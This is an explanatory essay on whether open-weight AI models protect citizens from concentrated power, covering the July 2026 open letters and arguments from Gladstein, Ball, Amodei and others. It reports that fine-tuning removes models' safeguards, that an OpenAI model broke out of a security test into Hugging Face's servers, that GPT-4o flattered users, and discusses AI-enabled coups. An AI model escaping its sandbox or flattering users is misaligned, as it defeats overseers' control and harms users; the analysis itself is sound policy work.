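# Whether open-weight AI protects democracy from concentrated power

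## What it means to hold an AI model, and what political checks are

An open-weight AI model is one that its developer has published as a file, so that anyone can download it, run it and modify it. Most people instead use ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which send their text to a model on computers controlled by OpenAI, Anthropic or Google and return an answer. The users never get a copy of the model. As both kinds of AI have become more capable, people have begun to argue about which a free society should want. One camp holds that citizens who can use AI only through a company are at that company's mercy, and that ordinary people can keep rulers and large companies in check only if they own comparable tools. Others reply that criminals can download the files too, or that real power stays with whoever owns the computers needed to run them. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) summarizes the dispute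 as one over whether safety comes from spreading powerful AI or from containing it.

### Three ways of having a model

A model's *weights* are the billions of numbers, set during training, that together determine what it does. Training is the expensive part, and anyone with a copy of the weights can use the model without paying for training again. They can also change how it behaves by training it a little further on new examples, which is called *fine-tuning*. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes the cost and effort of fine-tuning as minimal.

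A *hosted* model, which the press usually calls "closed", stays on its provider's machines, and customers use it through an app or a programming interface. An open-weight release includes the weights and enough supporting files to run them, but generally not the training data or much of the code. A fully open release includes the data and code too. Companies often call open-weight models "open source", which overstates what they have released. Truthout's *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* points out that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires the complete training code and detailed information about the data. Most open-weight releases would not meet that definition.

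| | Hosted | Open-weight | Fully open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can read the user's queries? | The provider | Only the user, if the model runs on the user's own machine | As with open-weight |
| Who can change the model? | The provider, at any time; customers only as far as it permits | Anyone with a copy, by fine-tuning | Anyone with a copy, by fine-tuning or (given enough computing power) by retraining from scratch |
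| Who sets its rules? | The provider | Whoever runs the copy, within the law and a licence that is hard to enforce | As with open-weight |
| Who can end its use? | The provider, or a government that gives the provider an order | Nobody can delete every copy; a government can outlaw use and punish the people it catches | As with open-weight |

The last two columns are nearly the same, so the political argument is mostly about weights. Without the data and code, however, outsiders cannot rebuild the model or find out what went into it.

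Privacy is the clearest difference between hosted and downloaded models. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reports that Meta's policies allow it to train on nearly every interaction with its hosted assistant, though Meta has recently added an incognito mode. Someone running a model on a home computer sends nothing to anyone. In CNN's *Open vs. closed* (2026), an executive at the French developer Mistral said that firms in sensitive, regulated industries such as finance are especially keen on open models.

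The provider of a hosted model also keeps control after launch. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists what the provider can still do: update the safety filters, cut off access, watch for misuse, and shut the model down. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) lists five properties that set open models apart: broader access, easier customisation, the ability to adapt and run the model locally, the provider's inability to withdraw access, and its inability to monitor users. Whether losing these powers is a bad thing depends on who is being watched. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of a Reddit forum for people who run models themselves, found users who seek out the same properties that safety researchers list as risks, because they reject a company's right to decide what they may ask.

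*Revocable access* is use of AI that a provider or government can end, restrict or alter without the user's consent. Access to every hosted model is revocable. In June 2026, for example, the Trump administration effectively forced Anthropic to take its Claude Fable 5 model off the market for several weeks.

A developer can't recall a model file once it has been released. Anyone who downloads the file can copy it to other machines without the developer knowing, and the model runs without contacting the developer, who therefore has no chance to refuse a use. Publishing a safer version doesn't help much, since the old one still works. Even weights released to a limited group can leak. Meta once gave the weights of its LLaMA model only to academic researchers and others it approved case by case, but within about a week somebody had leaked them onto a public file-sharing network (Seger, Ovadya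 and colleagues, *Democratising AI*, 2023). Licences are a weak substitute for a recall. Meta's terms forbade military use of its open-weight models, but Özcan and colleagues note allegations that the Chinese military used them anyway.

Owning a model file does not give someone *compute*, the processing hardware and running time needed to train or run a model. To produce each fragment of text, a computer has to do arithmetic with a large share of the weights, and it must keep them in fast memory to run at a usable speed. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fills about a thousand gigabytes, while an ordinary laptop has sixteen or thirty-two gigabytes of memory. *Open AI in the Wild* cites earlier work claiming that even the most open models are out of reach without a data centre. This is true of the largest models but plainly too strong for the small ones that people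 in that study run at home. Anyone whose hardware is too small for the model they want to run has to rent machines. A cloud company can stop renting them out and may be able to see what runs on them, so some of the dependence returns. But the customer can move the same file to another provider, which a ChatGPT subscriber cannot do.

### Power and what can stop it

People who argue for ownership fear *concentration of power*, a situation in which a few people can impose decisions on the rest and nobody can stop or remove them. A company with most of a market is powerful, but power is not concentrated in this sense if a court can break the company up or its customers can leave. *Extreme power concentration*, an overview by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours of how AI might change the distribution of power, concedes that power is still fairly spread out today. No country earns more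 than a quarter of world GDP, no company earns as much as one per cent, and over two billion people live in electoral democracies.

80,000 Hours worries about what happens when large undertakings stop needing large numbers of people. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon takes 1.5 million to run. Anyone attempting something on that scale has had to convince many people that it was at least tolerable, and some of them could always have refused. If AI systems did the work, nobody would need convincing. The extreme version is an *AI-enabled coup*, a seizure of power in which AI does work that once needed the cooperation of many people. This is a forecast, and 80,000 Hours acknowledges that AI progress might instead spread, with many firms offering equally good models.

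The holder of such power could be an AI company that had pulled far ahead of its competitors. It could be a government, which already has police and an army and might build or commandeer the best models. Or it could be a small group inside either one, such as a chief executive and a few engineers working behind the board's back, or a president and some loyal officials working around the legislature. These cases overlap in practice (an illustrative scenario from 80,000 Hours has a council of officials and AI executives), but the distinction matters because a remedy for one can make another worse. For example, a law that lets a government inspect and block a company's models restrains the company but adds to the government's power.

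A *check* is any person, group or institution that can block, expose or remove those who hold power. Voters remove governments at elections. Judges block unlawful orders, if officials obey their rulings. Journalists expose abuses of power, which achieves little unless someone else can act on what they find. Rival firms check a company by giving its customers an alternative. Officials, soldiers or employees can stop a plan by refusing an order, even after every formal safeguard has failed.

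Open-weight models help some political checks much more than others. Rival firms can build on a released model and undercut the market leader. A newspaper might use one to search leaked documents without showing them to an AI provider. It is much harder to see how a downloaded model would help a judge whose ruling the army ignores.

### What "democratising" AI can mean

Companies that release models often say they are democratising AI. Seger and colleagues found four things people mean by this: wider use of AI, wider participation in developing it, wider sharing of the profits, and wider influence over decisions about it. Three senses matter for the argument about power, and they do not quite match these four.

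Wide use means that many people can use AI, on whatever terms. A free hosted chatbot achieves this without the provider giving up any control. Wide ownership means that many people hold models that others can't take away. An open-weight release achieves this, but the people who download the model own only a copy. They get no share in the developer's profits and no vote on what it builds next, and Truthout objects to the whole vocabulary of openness for this reason.

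The remaining sense is collective decision, in which the people AI affects have a say in who may build and use it, through legislatures, regulators, citizens' assemblies or similar bodies. Seger and colleagues think this sense takes precedence, because a public that decides fairly might restrict access, as publics already do with certain medicines. In *What's Democratic About 'Democratizing AI'?*, Acosta-Navas, Kugelberg and colleagues use the example of a 1950s children's science kit that contained real uranium to argue that giving everyone access to something does not amount to democracy.

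This seems right about the meaning of the words, but it is an incomplete answer to people who want citizens to own models, because it assumes that the collective procedure works. They fear that whoever controls the best AI will capture that procedure, and they see widely held copies as a safeguard for when votes no longer count. Whether the copies would help in that situation is a separate question.

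### The two letters of July 2026

These ideas were in the background of a public quarrel in the summer of 2026. On 16 July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the *frontier*, the most capable models at the time. Officials in Washington discussed sanctions, a trade blacklist for Chinese makers of open models, and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with them, according to New York Times reporting cited in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*.

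The industry replied on 24 July, when Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, shared an open letter in his first post on X, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post*. The letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), initially had 25 signers, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir, Mistral and the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Google and OpenAI joined over the weekend, Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reported. By 3 August, Microsoft's copy of the letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), listed more than 270 signers, including Amazon and SpaceX. Apple and Anthropic had not signed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a reply that opposed a ban but disputed the letter's claims about security.

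The signers argue that open weights let start-ups, universities and public institutions build on advanced models without training their own. They say open weights also increase competition, lower prices and keep customers from being locked into one supplier. On security, they admit that developers can't control weights once they are released and that modified versions are hard to trace. They answer that defenders need models as good as the attackers', and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They ask for more compute for start-ups and researchers, shared training data and tools, and no "premature restrictions". They also defend distillation, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as training a "student" model to imitate the outputs of a more powerful "teacher". American officials had just accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic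 model.

Very little of the letter is about checks on government, and the words "democracy", "citizen" and "government" do not appear in it. The signers warn of the economic gains from AI being "concentrated in a few hands", by which they mean model providers. They use "sovereignty" several times to mean roughly that a business or a country should not depend on someone else's product. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, came closer to the political argument four days later in a Wall Street Journal article. He asked whether superintelligence would be "restricted to a few institutions" or would empower everyone, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026).

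Several of the signers have a financial interest in keeping open models available. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, explains that Nvidia sells more chips when more people run models, and that firms such as Replit, which build products on other companies' models, want cheap ones. Anthropic sells hosted models and has the opposite interest. OpenAI sells them too, and the New York Times reported that it was privately lobbying to restrict Chinese open models although it had signed, according to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*. These interests don't make either side's arguments wrong, but they do make a long list of corporate names poor evidence that open weights protect anybody's liberty. Support for openness also isn't limited to democracies. A week before Huang's post, Xi Jinping told a conference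 in Shanghai that China stood for openness in AI.

On 4 August the White House told companies that open-weight models would be exempt from its new voluntary testing programme, according to sources who spoke to The Straits Times (*China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*). By mid-October there was still no ban or other blanket restriction, according to Zhou (2026) in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*.

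More than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies signed the other letter of that week, "Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, names Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among them. They fear that AI systems will soon design their own successors faster than people can understand or control the results. They ask the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools that a deliberate slowdown would need, but they do not ask anyone to slow down now. Truthout worries that such a scheme would make the same few companies indispensable in defining the dangers and writing the rules. The scheme would also rely on governments to use those tools well, and neither group of signers discusses what citizens could do about a government that used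 its control of AI against them.

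## The case that citizens must own AI nobody can withdraw

In November, the Journal of Democracy published *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* (Gladstein, 2026), an essay by Alex Gladstein, chief strategy officer of the Human Rights Foundation. It opens with a dissident alone at her laptop late at night, perhaps in Iran, India or Thailand. She has to plan a protest by morning and can't finish without an AI's help. If she asks ChatGPT or Claude, her questions go to a company, and the authorities may get them from there. So she downloads an open-weight model, plans the protest on her own machine and gets the word out before dawn.

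Gladstein concludes that open weights are the "only way" dissidents, journalists and election monitors can use AI without exposing their plans. Other writers start from a fear of companies, or of elected governments, and end up somewhere similar. Their shared reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Advanced AI becomes necessary for taking part in political and economic life.
2. Whoever controls access to an AI model can refuse its users, watch them or steer them.
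3. Governments and companies have reasons to do this to people who challenge them.
4. Only possession of a model removes that control.
5. People cannot hold the powerful to account with tools that the powerful can refuse them, watch or steer.
6. So citizens cannot hold the powerful to account unless they possess advanced AI.

The first four steps are factual claims. Step 1 is a forecast, steps 2 and 3 concern how hosted services work and what their owners and governments want, and step 4 is a claim about technology and law that depends heavily on the word "only". Step 5, which people usually leave unstated, is mostly a political value judgement, because it sets how secure a check must be to count as one. Getting from the conclusion to a policy of letting developers release everything requires another value judgement, that accountability is worth whatever harm criminals do with the same files.

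Step 6 makes the strong claim that there can be no accountability without possession. A weaker claim is that possession is a useful safeguard alongside courts, elections and competing suppliers. If the strong claim is true, a ban on open weights would end accountability no matter what else a country did. If only the weaker claim is true, other safeguards might make up for the loss. Most of the writers below give reasons only for the weaker claim, including some who write as if they had established the strong one.

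### OpenAI's founding argument and its critics

A version of this argument was OpenAI's founding idea. The *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* show that in May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that humanity would almost certainly not stop developing AI, and that it would be good for "someone other than Google" to do it first. That December they and others announced a non-profit research company. Its launch statement called for AI to be an extension of individual human wills, distributed as broadly and evenly "as is possible safely". MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) and Conn (2015), in *OpenAI Announced*, both recorded that wording at the time. The copy now on the company's website, OpenAI (2015), says "as possible", without "safely".

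The journalist Steven Levy asked OpenAI's founders whether free AI would also empower a Dr. Evil. Altman answered that most people are good and together contain the bad ones, and that many AIs would contain bad actors in the same way. He worried about a single AI vastly more powerful than everything else, with nothing to counteract it. The founders were thinking about Google and lone villains, and said little about citizens and their governments.

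Six days after the launch, the blogger Scott Alexander objected in Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015). He imagined a race between Dr. Good, who is willing to spend years testing because a badly designed AI could escape human control, and Dr. Amoral, who only wants to finish first. If Dr. Good publishes each discovery, Dr. Amoral can use it immediately, so the most careless developer sets the pace. Alexander also feared a "hard takeoff", in which AI goes from far below human ability to far above it within weeks or months, leaving no period when everyone had an AI and the AIs balanced each other.

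Alexander also doubted that concentration was bad enough to justify the gamble. He argued that if AI improves slowly, governments have time to break up a monopolist. If it improves so fast that one user could defeat the American military before anyone reacted, giving everybody the designs is a terrible idea. This is a good reply to someone who fears Google but a much weaker one to someone who fears the government, because it relies on the government to restrain the monopolist. Against the fear of government, he mainly offered the example of the late 1940s, when only the United States had nuclear weapons and, he thought, mostly failed to press its advantage.

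Safety researchers were divided, as Krakovna (2016) observed in *Clopen AI*. Many feared careless developers, and many feared leaving a few people to decide what values a powerful AI would have. The philosopher Nick Bostrom addressed openness in a paper circulating by August 2016 and published in a journal in 2017. He thought that in the short run, publishing code and research would spread existing techniques a little faster, which was mostly good. Closer to the arrival of very advanced AI, openness about code and science could tighten the race, so that a developer who paused for safety work would lose. Hibbard (2016), in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, disagreed. He expected the first human-level AI to need large-scale computing, which made a sudden takeoff less of a worry.

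By then, OpenAI's leaders had privately conceded much of Alexander's point. On 2 January 2016 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's DeepMind, emailed Musk a link to the post and warned him that open-sourcing AI might increase the danger to the world. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, told Musk that it would make sense to be less open as they got closer to building AI. He wrote that the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was fine not to share the science, though sharing everything was still right for the time being because it helped with recruitment. Musk replied "Yup". Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) reproduces the whole exchange from court records, and OpenAI (2024) had earlier published part of it to defend itself against Musk's lawsuit. In its launch statement, OpenAI had talked about spreading AI itself,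 but in a later mission statement it promised to spread the *benefits* of artificial general intelligence as widely as possible, which a company can do without giving anyone a copy of the AI.

OpenAI says it also realized in early 2017 that it would need vast amounts of compute, costing billions of dollars a year. This changed what a release could achieve. Alexander returned to the subject in August 2026, in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, and explained that he had originally expected AI to consist of algorithms that could leak, allowing anyone with a copy to become a frontier laboratory. People who download a model today can use it but can't develop its successor, which he finds less frightening. It is also less empowering, because they still depend on somebody else for the next model.

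In July 2023 Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, argued against proposals to require developers of the largest AI models to get a licence because they could concentrate political power. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, Howard (2023) reasoned that licences would not stop anyone rich enough to train a model or unscrupulous enough to steal one. He argued that such groups would have humanity's most powerful technology while everyone else was shut out, and that they "could become more powerful than any state". He wrote that large gaps in power have historically led to violence and the subservience of whole societies.

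Howard's remedy is milder than his forecast. In his abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Jeremy Howard on AI Safety and the Age of Disenlightenment* (2023), he calls for openness, humility and broad consultation, and describes the balance between "defending society and empowering society to defend itself" as delicate. In April 2024, in remarks quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, he proposed regulating high-risk uses of AI instead of its development. None of this requires the strong claim. And if a group could outgrow a state because it had the best model and the most compute, publishing a somewhat weaker model wouldn't obviously restore the balance.

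### How much people will depend on AI

Gladstein thinks activists already depend on AI. He writes that nobody can fight a computerised tyrant with a typewriter, or an AI-powered dictator without AI. He is also unusually hopeful about who gains. In a Human Rights Foundation interview, *HRF’s Alex Gladstein Discusses AI and the Future of Human Rights* (2026), he said that Vladimir Putin already has armies, banks, lawyers and design firms, and that ordinary people will soon have almost all of that. *How AI Agents Are Empowering Human-Rights Defenders* (2026), the first of his two Journal of Democracy essays, argues that an assistant able to do the work of a publicity firm or investigators adds a great deal for dissident groups, which typically have neither, and much less for a ruler who already pays people to do it.

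That is plausible for websites, reports and videos. It is less plausible for surveillance, because rulers used to lack enough people to read and listen to everything, and Gladstein himself describes how far China has automated that work. An assistant also cannot substitute for Putin's army.

His evidence comes from training activists. In January 2026 a free "personal agent" called OpenClaw became popular. It lets users connect almost any AI model and have it carry out tasks for them. The Human Rights Foundation then set up an "Agent Camp" with a company called Finite to teach activists to use such tools. By November it had worked with dozens of well-known campaigners, including Srdja Popovic of Serbia, Roya Mahboob of Afghanistan and Leopoldo López of Venezuela. Gladstein has seen activists with no programming background build online museums about political prisoners, apps for the families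 of jailed dissidents, and ways to send messages when the internet is down. He says work that once cost ten thousand dollars or more now costs ten or a hundred.

These examples come from an officer of the organisation that runs the training. Gladstein says the activists "dramatically" scaled up their work, but he reports no measured outcomes, such as how many people use the new tools or how the trainees fared against similar groups without training. The foundation's app also lets activists choose between a private model and a frontier model from Anthropic or OpenAI, so they may have done some of this work on hosted models. The examples make it more believable that AI helps activists, but they don't show that owning the AI was what helped.

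In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, Mark Zuckerberg imagines that only one person has a superintelligent lawyer. That person would have an unfair advantage in court, even when in the wrong. If everybody had one, justice would be fairer than it is now. From this and similar cases he concludes that safety depends on a balance of power in which everyone has superintelligence. But the thought experiment works just as well if the lawyer runs on Meta's servers instead of the client's own computer, and the personal agents he promises in the essay are a service that Meta will offer. Zuckerberg also thinks that police and armed forces should keep more compute than the public, and sometimes better models, so that defenders are always stronger than criminals. This is reasonable if the state obeys the law, but it would also give a lawless state an advantage over its citizens.

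### Refusing, watching and steering users

Gladstein worries most about surveillance. A government can ask Anthropic or OpenAI for what people have typed into their hosted models, and a spy or a rogue employee can steal it. He expects large AI companies to comply with governments' requests to stay in business in some countries, and he points to the companies' transparency reports for details.

A company can also refuse people without meaning to harm them. Gladstein writes that hosted models generally require a card from a bank the provider trusts, and that billions of people don't have one. This overstates the problem somewhat, since hundreds of millions of people use free versions. Safety rules can also shut out the wrong person. Coin Center's *America Should Out-Open China* describes how an OpenAI model broke out of a security test in 2026 and got into Hugging Face's servers. When Hugging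 Face's staff tried to investigate with commercial frontier models, the models refused to process the attack code, so the staff finished the investigation with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on their own machines. And a government order can cut off everyone at once, as happened with Claude Fable 5.

Steering is harder for users to notice. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic had a policy that let its product give worse answers, without telling the user, to people who seemed to be training competing models. Researchers objected, and Anthropic reversed it. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, the entrepreneur Andy Konwinski argued that the reversal didn't settle the matter. "The problem is that they assumed the decision was theirs to make," he wrote. He thinks an institution that controls access to the most advanced AI can come to see itself as governing the technology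 as well as building it, even if thoughtful people run it.

Providers can refuse, watch and steer users, and a government may want to use these powers against its critics. The policy analyst Dean Ball, who worked on the Trump administration's AI action plan, discussed this risk in March 2026, just after the Department of War labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk". In Interconnects' *Dean Ball on open models and government control*, he said that he expects to depend on AI in daily life, including for speech and the exercise of his liberties. Officials will have legitimate security reasons to control AI, but they may also dislike citizens using it to challenge existing power structures, including the government. Outsiders can find it hard to tell these two motives apart, which makes abuse easier to excuse.

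The case about motives is strongest for authoritarian governments, which already watch and silence people by other means. It is weaker for companies, because a provider that spied on its customers for political reasons would lose many of them if they found out and could switch to another provider. But a company that fears losing its licence to operate in a country may do what that country's government wants.

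### Whether only possession will do

Gladstein's July essay includes an alternative to owning a model. Since May 2026 the foundation's app has been able to use a model inside a *trusted execution environment*, a sealed area of a cloud computer whose contents the operator can't read. Gladstein compares it to the messaging service Signal, whose servers pass on messages that Signal can't open. He concludes that access depends on open-weight models becoming the standard, "or at least" becoming available at scale in these sealed environments. If that alternative works, the dissident doesn't need her own copy, and the phrase "only way" in his November essay is too strong.

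However, the sealed computer only addresses surveillance. Its operator can still turn it off or stop serving a whole country. Open weights help less directly here, because any cloud company can offer a released model, and a user whom one company refuses can try another. This is a good argument for releasing models, but it doesn't show that each citizen must hold one.

Owning a model also leaves people more exposed to outside control than the argument assumes. The police can seize a dissident's laptop, along with everything the dissident has asked the model on it. Gladstein says nobody can stop people from downloading a model from a site like Hugging Face. But he also says Nvidia now owns Hugging Face, and a government that censors the internet can block the site, though people could still share copies on memory sticks. He calls local AI the "holy grail" but admits it is at an early stage,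 because the models that fit on a phone aren't strong enough to run the agents activists need.

Someone who owns a model may not own the software around it. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, thinks power is moving to this software, often called the *harness*, because it determines what the AI can look at, remember and do. In *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*, Krikorian (2026) compares this to farmers buying tractors outright and then finding that the manufacturer had kept control of the software. He wants developers to use open harnesses and store an agent's memory in portable formats. His aim is to protect people's ability to leave a supplier, and owning the weights is only part of that.

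Developers can also train bias or censorship into a model. Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union (in *Open vs. Closed: The Battle for the Future of Language Models*, 2025) cites DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese open-weight model that censored topics such as the Tiananmen Square massacre. The American company Perplexity released a fine-tuned version to remove the censorship. Stanley says it's unclear how thoroughly such repairs work, but outsiders can't attempt them on a closed model. He favors openness because it lets researchers find and sometimes fix hidden bias, and because it spreads expertise, so that no single model matters too much. Stanley doesn't make the strong claim, and these benefits support the weak one because they reach people who never download a model.

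### Freedom that depends on permission

Many advocates of ownership would object to relying on providers even if the providers behaved perfectly and no government ever pressured them. Konwinski writes that good intentions are not a governance system. Alexander contrasts free *yeomen*, small farmers who owned their land, with *serfs*, who worked a lord's land on the lord's terms. A serf with a generous lord might eat better than a yeoman, but he would still depend on the lord's permission. Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026) similarly argues that, in AI safety, no party should have a monopoly on intelligence, even a well-meaning one. It notes that there were real Soviet spies in the McCarthy years and real terrorists when Edward Snowden worked at the National Security Agency, but that Americans later decided the loss of liberty hadn't been worth it.

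No measurement could settle this disagreement, because someone who cares mainly about how people are treated will see little wrong with a kind provider. But even a reader who sides with the yeomen can reject the strong claim. Citizens of democracies rely on banks, telephone networks and power companies, any of which could cut them off, and they still remove governments. Laws restrict when these companies may refuse a customer, and courts enforce those laws. Advocates of ownership reply that laws hold only while rulers have something to fear, which is also the older argument for cheap weapons in private hands.

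The precedents they cite don't all support citizen ownership. Konwinski's is the internet, which stayed open because engineers such as Vint Cerf and Tim Berners-Lee built it on shared protocols that anyone could use without permission. A common standard and a choice of suppliers protected internet users, though hardly any of them own the cables. His own proposal would not put models in people's homes either. He rejects "openness at all costs" and wants a research commons, with public and philanthropic money and frontier-scale compute, where scientists could do advanced work without joining one of a few private companies. That would create more institutions able to examine and compete with the leading laboratories.

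Coin Center's precedent, encryption, suits the strong claim better. In the 1990s the American government promoted the Clipper Chip, which would have encrypted people's calls while keeping a way in for the authorities. It failed, and people now use encryption whose keys they hold themselves. Possession matters here because a conversation isn't private from the state if the state has a copy of the key. The comparison works well for the dissident's private questions but less well for power more broadly, because a good encryption program protects a citizen about as well as it protects a general, while a citizen's downloaded model may be much weaker than the general's.

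### Open weights as insurance

Ball's defence of open weights avoids most of these difficulties. He expects a decades-long fight over who controls AI, and says people in it need "an insurance policy, and open weight is the insurance policy". Nobody has to use open models every day for this to work. If a government or a company makes hosted AI unusable or untrustworthy, people can move to models already in circulation, and the knowledge that they can may discourage the abuse. Ball says officials abroad already worry that an American president angry with a country such as Brazil might switch off public services there that run on American models.

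In the same conversation, Ball doubted that open models would be reliable insurance. He thought the gap between them and the American frontier was widening, and he was pessimistic about them over the next five years, though not in the long run. Gladstein wrote four months later that the gap was closing rapidly. Ball also thought that nobody should count on companies, American or Chinese, to keep releasing models out of goodwill. Somebody has to pay for each new model, and he suggested that sovereign wealth funds and pension funds might. Ball has since raised an objection to open weights.

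Meta's record shows why citizens shouldn't rely on a company's goodwill for access to open models. In 2024 Mark Zuckerberg called open source necessary to keep power from concentrating in a small number of companies, but a year later he was more cautious about it (Fortune, 2025). In August 2026 he said that Meta would resume open releases, starting with Muse Glimmer, and that its independent board would have the power to approve the safety criteria for them, Axios reported. People can keep the models they already have, but Meta still decides whether to release more.

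Despite his image of serfs, Alexander writes that there are ways to be yeomen in a world of advanced AI without open weights, "but they're fewer and harder". This is the weak claim, and the arguments seem to support little more than that. The strong claim is most plausible for a dissident whose government can reach every provider she might use, though even she may be able to manage with a sealed computer abroad. In other settings, owning a model mainly protects people from particular abuses, such as a company reading their questions or a sudden loss of service.

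Someone who holds the strong claim can accept a lot of crime in exchange for self-government, but someone who holds only the weak one has to weigh the protection open weights give against the harm criminals do with them. Alexander, who considers himself neutral, would let the releases continue for now. He expects criminals to use open models for hacking, and perhaps for small biological attacks, and governments to ban the models once that happens.

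## The case that unrestricted release arms criminals

When someone runs a downloaded model on their own laptop, no company can refuse their questions, read them or take the model away, and this protects criminals as well as dissidents. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) trace both the benefits and the dangers of open weights to the lack of central control, which spreads power and lets outsiders do research but also makes misuse very hard to stop. Opponents of unrestricted release don't usually deny the benefits, but they argue that once a model is dangerous enough, a handful of its users could do harm that outweighs the good done by all the others.

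### From a download to a disaster

The argument starts with the fact that a developer who publishes a model's weights can't control who gets them. Most people who download a model want help with something, and according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, many of them will probably lack the skill or incentive to remove its safeguards. The worry is about the few who are highly motivated.

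Those few face only a small obstacle. Developers protect hosted models partly with separate programs that scan requests and answers, but anyone running their own copy can leave these off. Developers also train the model itself to refuse dangerous requests, but further training can reverse that. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open text models to disable their safeguards. They say enough fine-tuning will undo any model's safeguards, so developers can at best make the job slow and expensive. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) warns that even fine-tuning on harmless data can unintentionally weaken a model's safety training. Britain's AI Security Institute tested two leading open models on hacking tasks in 2026 and found that their safeguards barely interfered (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models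 on Cyber?*).

A developer could instead filter the training data so that the model never learns dangerous material that a user could later unlock. The results so far are mixed. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which filtering significantly reduced what models knew about biological risks. In one, the filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training, though it also removed many harmless documents. Another team's filter had no useful effect on OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss. Filtering out hacking knowledge looks harder still, because defenders need much of it too. This step of the argument is therefore solid for hacking but less certain for biology.

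Once a model's weights are released, the developer can neither monitor the model nor recall it, so mistakes are permanent. In April 2025 outsiders found that an updated version of OpenAI's hosted GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. OpenAI can't do the same with its open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month.

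The last step of the argument is that some attacks, unlike burglary or fraud, would do intolerable damage even if only one attacker succeeded. *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay by Amodei, argues that AI could make such attackers more common. A mass killing needs both motive and ability, and until now few people have had both. Someone able to release a plague probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a disciplined personality and a lot to lose. There are exceptions, such as the cult Aum Shinrikyo, which killed 14 people with nerve gas in Tokyo in 1995, but none of the attackers he cites managed to use a contagious agent. Amodei fears that an AI able to coach an average person through the whole process would give "the disturbed loner" the expert's ability. He writes that the motive "only has to materialize once", even if it is extremely rare.

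Amodei considers the best objection to be that such people may never try. A plague could infect the person who releases it, doesn't suit the military fantasies of many violent people, and would take months of patience. He calls this flimsy protection, because motives can change and organised terrorists are patient.

His essay is mostly about AI that people rent, so it isn't an argument against open weights alone. He admits that users can trick any hosted model into breaking its rules. Anthropic therefore runs an additional system that detects and blocks biological weapons content. This system accounts for close to 5% of the cost of running some of its models. No law requires other companies to do the same. A hosted model without such a system may be nearly as dangerous as a downloaded one, although its provider can still add the system later.

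### How one becomes enough

Suppose 10 million people hold a model, and each has a 1 in 10 million chance of using it to cause a catastrophe. (These numbers are illustrative, and nobody knows the real ones.) If people act independently, the chance that none of them causes a catastrophe is 0.9999999 to the power of 10 million, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one is about 63%. If only 100,000 vetted people hold the model, each with the same chance of misusing it, the chance of at least one catastrophe drops to about 1%.

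If N holders each have probability p of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. When p is small, this is very close to 1 − e^(−Np), which depends only on Np, the expected number of catastrophes. That number is 1 in the first case and 0.01 in the second.

John Sotos, a physician and retired Air Force colonel, used the same formula to estimate how long a civilisation can last once many of its members are able to end it. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (Sotos, 2021) gives the example of 3,000 biologists who have this ability, each with a one in a million chance of using it in any year. Civilisation then has an even chance of surviving 231 years, or 23 years if there are 30,000 such biologists.

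The formula is correct, but the answer changes a lot with what goes into it:

| Illustrative assumptions | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 10 million holders, each with a 1 in 10 million chance | 63% |
| 100,000 vetted holders, each with the same chance | 1% |
| 10 million holders, but defenders stop 99 of every 100 attacks | 1% |
| 10 million holders, of whom 1,000 are dangerous, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance | 63% |
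| A vetted group that includes 100 of those 1,000 dangerous people | 10% |
| 10 million holders, whose individual chance is equally likely to be 2 in 10 million or zero | 43% |

Real holders differ enormously in intent, but in the simple version vetting only reduces their number, as if it picked the 100,000 by lottery. If nearly all the danger comes from 1,000 people, the number of harmless users hardly matters, and vetting is only as good as its ability to identify those 1,000.

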